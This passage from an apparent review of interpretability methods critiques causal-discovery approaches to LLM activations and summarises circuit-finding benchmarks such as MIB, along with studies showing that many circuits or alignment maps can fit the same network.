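In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained small SAEs on GPT-2 Medium for three sets of 300 reasoning questions and kept the 64 most active features. They then learned a DAG by penalised least squares, without supplying an order. They describe the method as based on DAGMA, but the acyclicity penalty they print is the one from NOTEARS. The graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

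All the features come from layer 12. GPT-2 computes that layer's activations from earlier layers, so no feature in layer 12 can cause another, even at a different position in the text. (The SAE keeps only the 13 strongest features, so one feature can displace another, but this happens in the SAE, not in GPT-2.) The correct causal graph of GPT-2's own computation therefore has no arrows between these features. The learned arrows can at best summarise which features tend to appear together.

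Meherab and colleagues evaluated the graphs with a score that compares the effect of removing a well-connected feature with the effect of removing a random one. Features chosen using the graphs averaged 5.65, against 1.03 for a random baseline, and the difference was consistent across five random seeds.

However, the removal takes place in the learned linear model. Nobody reruns GPT-2. If W holds the learned weights, the effect of removing feature i simplifies to

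(total recorded activation of i) × (average weight of i's outgoing arrows in W)

The score therefore depends on the same learned graph it is meant to evaluate, so it can't show that the graph's arrows are right. It shows only that, if they are right, features with many arrows have large effects.

Features with no outgoing arrows also inflate the score. Their effect is zero, and the method caps the ratio at 10 when it divides by that zero. Meherab and colleagues report that many comparisons reached this cap. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows and all other features had equal effects, the score would be (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, even though the well-connected features would be no more influential than any other feature with an outgoing arrow. This is only an illustration, since the same assumptions would give random features a score of 2.75, not 1.03.

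In the valley example, a wrong graph would even score higher than the true one. In the fork X←Y→Z, only the river (Y) has outgoing arrows. Comparing it with each of the three variables, including itself, gives ratios of 10, 1 and 10, which average 7. In the true chain X→Y→Z, both the rain (X) and the river have an outgoing arrow, and the average is only about 4.

Meherab and colleagues suggest comparing well-connected features only with random features that have at least one arrow. This would remove the inflation but not the circularity. A better test would be to remove a feature from GPT-2 and measure features in a later layer, as Balcells and colleagues did.

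### Graphs of the text

Some methods use activations to learn about the input instead of the network. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) proposes one called ABCD (Attention-Based Causal Discovery). It returns a separate graph for each input, with that input's tokens as the variables.

ABCD takes the attention matrix A from the last attention layer, where each row contains one position's attention weights on the others. It treats AAᵀ as the covariance between tokens, calculates partial correlations from it, and uses them in a search algorithm that, like FCI, allows for hidden common causes. Rohekar and colleagues prove that the resulting equivalence class contains the correct graph if the training sequences came from causal models, the distribution is faithful, and the network represents every token perfectly.

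A small example shows how such a graph differs from the network's wiring. Suppose each of three positions pays equal attention to itself and all earlier positions:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Position 3 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The correlations from AAᵀ are 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.82 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.58 between tokens 1 and 3. These match the correlations in the original valley, so tokens 1 and 3 are independent given token 2. ABCD would therefore leave out the edge between them, even though the attention head uses token 1 directly when it calculates position 3. The result would be wrong as a map of the network's connections, but it is consistent with ABCD's own standard, because Rohekar and colleagues interpret attention as the total effect of one token on another, including effects through other tokens.

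Rohekar and colleagues tested the graphs by using them to find a small set of words that explains a prediction, meaning that hiding those words changes it. For film reviews of 60 tokens, the method's explanations averaged 3.5 words, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two methods that use attention weights directly. Hiding words is an intervention on the model's input, so the result is good evidence that the method finds influential words efficiently. The experiment doesn't test the arrows between words, and neither the reviews nor the film recommendations in a second experiment came with a known graph.

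Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, learn a causal graph of the concepts in a language model's activations. Some arrows in the graph link a concept to concepts at earlier tokens, and others link concepts at the same token. They prove that their method can recover the graph under conditions that include independent noise and a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere.

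A language model doesn't meet these conditions exactly. New tokens bring variation that could act as noise, but a single token affects many concepts at once, so the concepts' noise terms are unlikely to be independent. The activations can also take only a finite number of values, because the vocabulary is finite and texts have limited length, so they have no smooth density. The theorem might still be a useful approximation. But as in Causal Concept Graphs, both ends of every arrow come from the same layer, so the arrows describe patterns in the text as the model represents it, not steps in the model's calculation.

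### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that ranks PC, GES, LiNGAM and NOTEARS against one another on a network with a known circuit. Mechanistic Validity's web page *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* proposes part of such a test, which would run NOTEARS and PC on component activations and score their graphs against known circuits by SHD. Yin and colleagues describe the approach behind NOTEARS as largely unexplored for finding circuits.

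Researchers could run this comparison on InterpBench, but they would need to test each method both with and without the computation order. The tests with the order would show which method chooses edges best, with CircuitLasso as a natural control, and the tests without it would show whether any method can infer edge directions from real activations.

The second test would need to check whether sorting the variables by variance is enough to recover their order. If researchers recorded a transformer's running total after every layer, and each layer added an independent contribution of equal variance, the variances would rise in the ratio 1, 2, 3, as in the valley example. NOTEARS could then use the rising variances to recover the order, as it does in ordinary simulations. Layers that partly cancel earlier ones, such as the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues found, could weaken or reverse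 the pattern. Researchers could record each component's own output instead, but they would still have to measure the variances, which might also change with depth.

Another useful test network would have a deliberately duplicated component, with only one copy feeding the output. Which copy that is can't be determined from recordings, so a method that confidently picked one would be unjustified even if it picked correctly.

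## Trained networks in which no circuit is known for certain

The networks people most want to understand, such as language models, have no known circuit. Researchers therefore can't count the wrong edges in a recovered circuit, so they usually judge it by how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces. This lets them compare methods on real language models. But several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour, so a circuit that scores well may not be the mechanism the network uses.

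### Circuit faithfulness as a curve

The benchmark *MIB* includes prompts in which Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick then offers someone a nail. The network should complete the sentence with "John". In one counterfactual version John makes the offer, so the right answer is "Nick". Let m be how much more strongly the network prefers "John" to "Nick" on the original prompt. To test a circuit C, researchers replace everything outside it with values from the counterfactual prompt and measure m again. The circuit faithfulness is

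f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If m is 4 for the whole network, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. It can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

A method can usually raise f by keeping more edges, so a single value is weak evidence of the method's quality. *MIB* therefore measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots it against the share of edges kept. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. A method that finds only the helpful components can have a CPR well above 1, but its circuits behave differently from the network. CMD is therefore more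 relevant for explaining what the network does.

If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network, the CMD is 0.75, because the two largest sizes are 50% and 100% and the curve between them is a straight line. Random circuits are about as bad, scoring between 0.68 and 0.75. If circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5%, the CMD would be about 0.035. If they needed only 1%, it would be below 0.01. Differences of a few hundredths can therefore matter.

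Neither area depends on which edges the circuit contains. A circuit that includes only one of two redundant edges can have an f of 1, even though it would lose points for the missing edge if scored against the true graph.

### Methods compared on language models

*MIB* uses four language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The circuit comparison covers 11 combinations of model, task and difficulty, because some models can't do all the tasks (GPT-2, for example, can do only IOI).

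The benchmark also includes a small transformer trained to contain a simplified IOI circuit, in the style of InterpBench. The circuit's edges are known, so methods can be scored on it by the area under the ROC curve. The table compares those scores with CMD on the trained models that all ten methods could handle.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen, multiple choice (lower is better) |
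|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
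| Node patching, single gradient | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The three versions of EAP differ in the value they use to replace an activation. One version of EAP-IG takes its intermediate points between the two prompts, and the other takes them between the activations at each layer. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. The node methods score single neurons instead of edges. Edge activation patching measures the exact effect of replacing each edge, but it was too slow for the larger networks.

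Across all the trained models, the input version of EAP-IG performed best on average on both CMD and CPR. The activation version and uniform gradient sampling did nearly as well on CMD, but the activation version is slower, and uniform gradient sampling needs too much memory for the larger models.

### Whether the known-circuit ranking carries over

The rank correlation between the known-circuit scores and the CMD scores is about 0 for GPT-2, 0.65 for Qwen on IOI and 0.55 for Qwen on multiple choice. With only ten methods, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of about 0.65 or higher. On IOI, the correlation between the GPT-2 and Qwen rankings is only 0.47, so the known-circuit scores predicted the Qwen ranking at least as well as the GPT-2 scores did.

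Edge activation patching accounts for much of the mismatch with GPT-2. It was the best of the ten methods on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit, and without it the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.35. *MIB* suggests that its results were uneven because the researchers ran it on fewer examples and because it tests edges one at a time. Fewer examples would normally add noise, which pulls the area towards 0.5. Its area of 0.28 means that true edges tended to rank below false ones, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the result.

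The ranking of replacement values also reversed between the known circuit and GPT-2. On the known circuit, EAP did slightly better with average or learned values than with counterfactual ones. On GPT-2, its CMD was about ten times as large with average or learned values, which is worse. *MIB* attributes the advantage of counterfactual values partly to the CMD test, which also uses them to replace activations. A method can therefore score better on trained models because it resembles the test, much as a causal-discovery method can score better on simulated data that fits its assumptions.

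Information flow routes is the method closest to causal discovery from recordings. It makes no interventions and keeps an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. On the known circuit, it tied with the input version of EAP-IG. On trained models it usually did far worse, and on IOI in Gemma and Llama it did worse than random circuits. These results are a reason for caution about CircuitLasso, which also relies on recordings and also matched EAP-IG on networks with known circuits.

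These comparisons can't show exactly why the rankings differ, because the known-circuit column measures edges in a specially built network, while the other columns measure behaviour in ordinary ones. Calculating CMD on the built network as well would help to separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the network. The known-circuit results also come from only one built network, which is a small sample.

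Rankings of methods on trained models can conflict even when every score is behavioural. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task in Pythia, a family of language models. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG scores edges separately, so its top edges may not form a connected path from input to output. The test was also stricter in one respect, because the circuit had to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary, not just above one alternative.

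### Locating a variable

The second part of *MIB* starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. For example, the hypothesis might be that Llama adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If so, when it calculates 17 + 25, some part of its activations should record that 7 + 5 produces a carry. If researchers replace that part with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts.

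A variable may be spread over many neurons, so methods first convert the activations into a different set of features. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which had the best results overall, trains a rotation of the activations so that a few of the rotated dimensions behave like the variable. For the position of the correct answer in Gemma's multiple-choice task, DAS averaged 77% across layers, compared with 63% for selecting from the original dimensions and 51% for selecting from sparse autoencoder features. In general, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the original dimensions. DAS had an advantage because it was the only method to learn its features from the hypothesised algorithm.

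The carry variable was much harder to find. Results were at chance in Gemma, and DAS averaged 54% in Llama. In Llama's middle layers, DAS seemed to succeed when the two sums differed only in whether they carried, probably because it had found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in those examples. With randomly chosen sums, this link disappeared and DAS failed completely.

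### Gains in the 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another resampled the training data and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign.

The clearest gains were in CPR. On IOI, the averaged method scored 2.43 in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for the input version of EAP-IG. The gains in CMD, where lower is better, were smaller. On GPT-2, the resampling method scored 0.02 and the input version of EAP-IG scored 0.03, but edge activation patching had already scored 0.01 on the private GPT-2 test in *MIB*. The resampling method did much worse than ordinary EAP on Llama's multiple-choice task, scoring 0.45 against 0.09.

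None of the entries has a score on the known circuit, so we can't tell whether they found more of the true edges or became better at choosing edges that do well on the behavioural test.

One team entered two methods for locating variables, both of which added non-linear steps to DAS. When Llama answered questions about cities, either method raised the average accuracy for locating the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Only one of them was tested on the carry variable, and it brought no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods may be flexible enough to find variables that the model doesn't contain, and call for further checks.

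### Many perfect explanations of one small network

In a small network, researchers can examine every circuit and count how many pass a given test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

When every possible circuit was run on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, 85 gave the right answer every time.

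They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count everything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Both readings are allowed if the later neurons can also be read consistently. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

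The researchers also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be written as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse". They listed 56 such formulas and tested two by interchange interventions. Both fitted perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 ways, not counting placements that were less complete versions of others.

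These counts probably overstate the number of distinct explanations. A working circuit usually still works with an extra connection that has no effect, and each such variant counts separately. XOR is also a weak test because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the added noise. But the two formulas describe different intermediate steps and both had perfect scores, so the problem isn't just overcounting.

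The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This suggests that networks with less spare capacity may be easier to explain uniquely, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. A full explanation would also need a circuit in the earlier layers, which were too large to search.

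The test can't distinguish between explanations that all fit, a problem that also arises with Markov-equivalent graphs. In causal discovery, an experiment can often distinguish between equivalent graphs, but this test already included interchange interventions, and both algorithms passed.

### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider how much freedom a researcher has when translating activations into an algorithm's variables. They call the translation an alignment map. DAS uses a linear one, but the definition of a successful alignment doesn't require this. They prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, under these conditions:

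- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Under the second condition, the activations identify the input exactly, so a flexible map can compute any fact about the input, including the value of any variable in the algorithm. Under the third, every output can be produced by some set of activations, so the map can also turn a change in that variable into activations that produce the predicted answer. The map then performs a computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

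The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on IOI in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, including the two smallest, which had never learned the task. They also reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, so it does not cover the two smallest models or those with random weights.

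In another task, the network was given two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. Accuracy fell in the third layer with linear maps but not with non-linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps might take the fall as evidence about where the network does its calculation.

Every kind of map failed on an algorithm that copied the first input before calculating the answer, with accuracy staying near 50%. The researchers attribute this to the maps still being too simple, since the network's activations did seem to contain the first input. So in practice, a non-linear map of limited size can't fit every algorithm.

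The map's accuracy was low when the IOI test used names absent from its training data, so it had partly memorised the names. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose this kind of failure, which may not show up if the test set repeats the training names.

### Networks with random weights as a control

Interpretability researchers sometimes call results like these "dead salmon" results, after a brain-scanning study in which a careless statistical analysis seemed to find activity in a dead fish. The counterpart of the fish is a network with random weights, which has the same architecture as the trained network and receives the same prompts but has learned nothing about the task. If a method finds the same algorithm in both networks, its score on the trained one isn't evidence that training produced that algorithm.

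This control uses random weights to test whether a method reports a mechanism when the network has learned none. The random circuits in *MIB* instead test whether a method chooses edges better than chance in a trained network, and a method could pass that test but fail this one.

In one example of this control, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had near-perfect accuracy before, during and after this point, so its score doesn't indicate when the model learned the task. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This makes the linear result more informative, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring it. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

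Passing the control doesn't show that an explanation is unique. Both XOR formulas could score perfectly on a trained network and badly on a random one, and the researcher would still have to choose between them.

A method may also miss real differences, so it needs a positive control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used small transformers trained to follow two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. Direct tests confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules, and the circuit-finding procedure detected the difference in these networks.

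### Different circuits for the same mechanism

With that control in place, the researchers tested whether a language model uses different mechanisms for common and rare words. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same five tokens earlier in the prompt. The researchers grouped tokens into four bands by frequency in the model's training data and added a mixed group. They ran ACDC three times per group on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

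The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rarer tokens tended to be larger. But circuits found with one band generally worked on the others too, and in the four larger models, the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations could also be swapped between bands without disrupting the copying. Repeating the search within a single band produced different circuits as well. The differences between bands therefore probably arose because the search had to choose among interchangeable edges, not because the model had specialised.

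The study defines circuits by connections between whole components, so the model could still process rare tokens differently at particular positions or in features within a component. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

The results depended heavily on how researchers evaluated the circuits. If a component has 100 outgoing connections and ACDC keeps one, some studies would test the circuit with all 100 in place, including the 99 that ACDC rejected. In these experiments, including the rejected connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones, and it hid most of the differences between circuits.

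### Stating assumptions and measuring uncertainty

The guarantee for PC holds under stated conditions, such as faithfulness of the distribution and no hidden common causes. Results about circuits also depend on conditions, including the counterfactual prompts, the replacement values, whether the test keeps selected connections or all of a component's connections, and which alignment maps are allowed. Readers can judge these results properly only if the researchers state those conditions.

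The choice of counterfactual prompt can change what a circuit explains. *MIB* notes that if the prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains how the model chooses the right name over a random name, rather than how it produces the right name in the first place. Similarly, a DAS result depends on the assumption that the model stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe this, and otherwise expect researchers to face a trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

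Researchers can also state how uncertain a circuit is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Three runs do not reliably remove unnecessary edges. If an unnecessary edge appears in 30% of runs, independently each time, it would appear in at least two of three runs 22% of the time, but in at least six of ten only 5% of the time.

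More runs don't solve the problem of interchangeable edges. If each run keeps exactly one of two equivalent edges at random, one of them must appear in at least two of three runs, and it will look stable even though the choice was arbitrary. With ten runs, each might appear five times, and the rule would discard both even though the circuit needs one of them.

A negative result should also be reported with the size of effect the test could have detected. In the copying experiments, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, for circuits tested on their own band. The results therefore count against large differences between common and rare tokens, but not against very small ones. This detection rate applies to only one comparison and doesn't establish that any of the circuits is the true one.

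### Whether a unique explanation is necessary

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, they may not need to know whether another explanation would work equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Defenders of DAS made a similar argument when critics objected that its interventions could activate pathways a network doesn't normally use. Part of their reply was that people can still use DAS explanations to predict and control behaviour.

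This is a reasonable standard, and some explanations in this section meet it. Someone who wants a small circuit that copies tokens could use several of the Pythia circuits, since they work on both common and rare tokens. Other explanations fail even this standard. The non-linear maps that memorised names scored perfectly on familiar names but couldn't predict the effect of interventions on new ones.

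Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. For people who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

The connections a circuit leaves out matter most when someone plans an untested intervention. If either of two connections can produce an unwanted behaviour and the circuit includes only one, an engineer who disables that one won't stop the behaviour, because the other still produces it.
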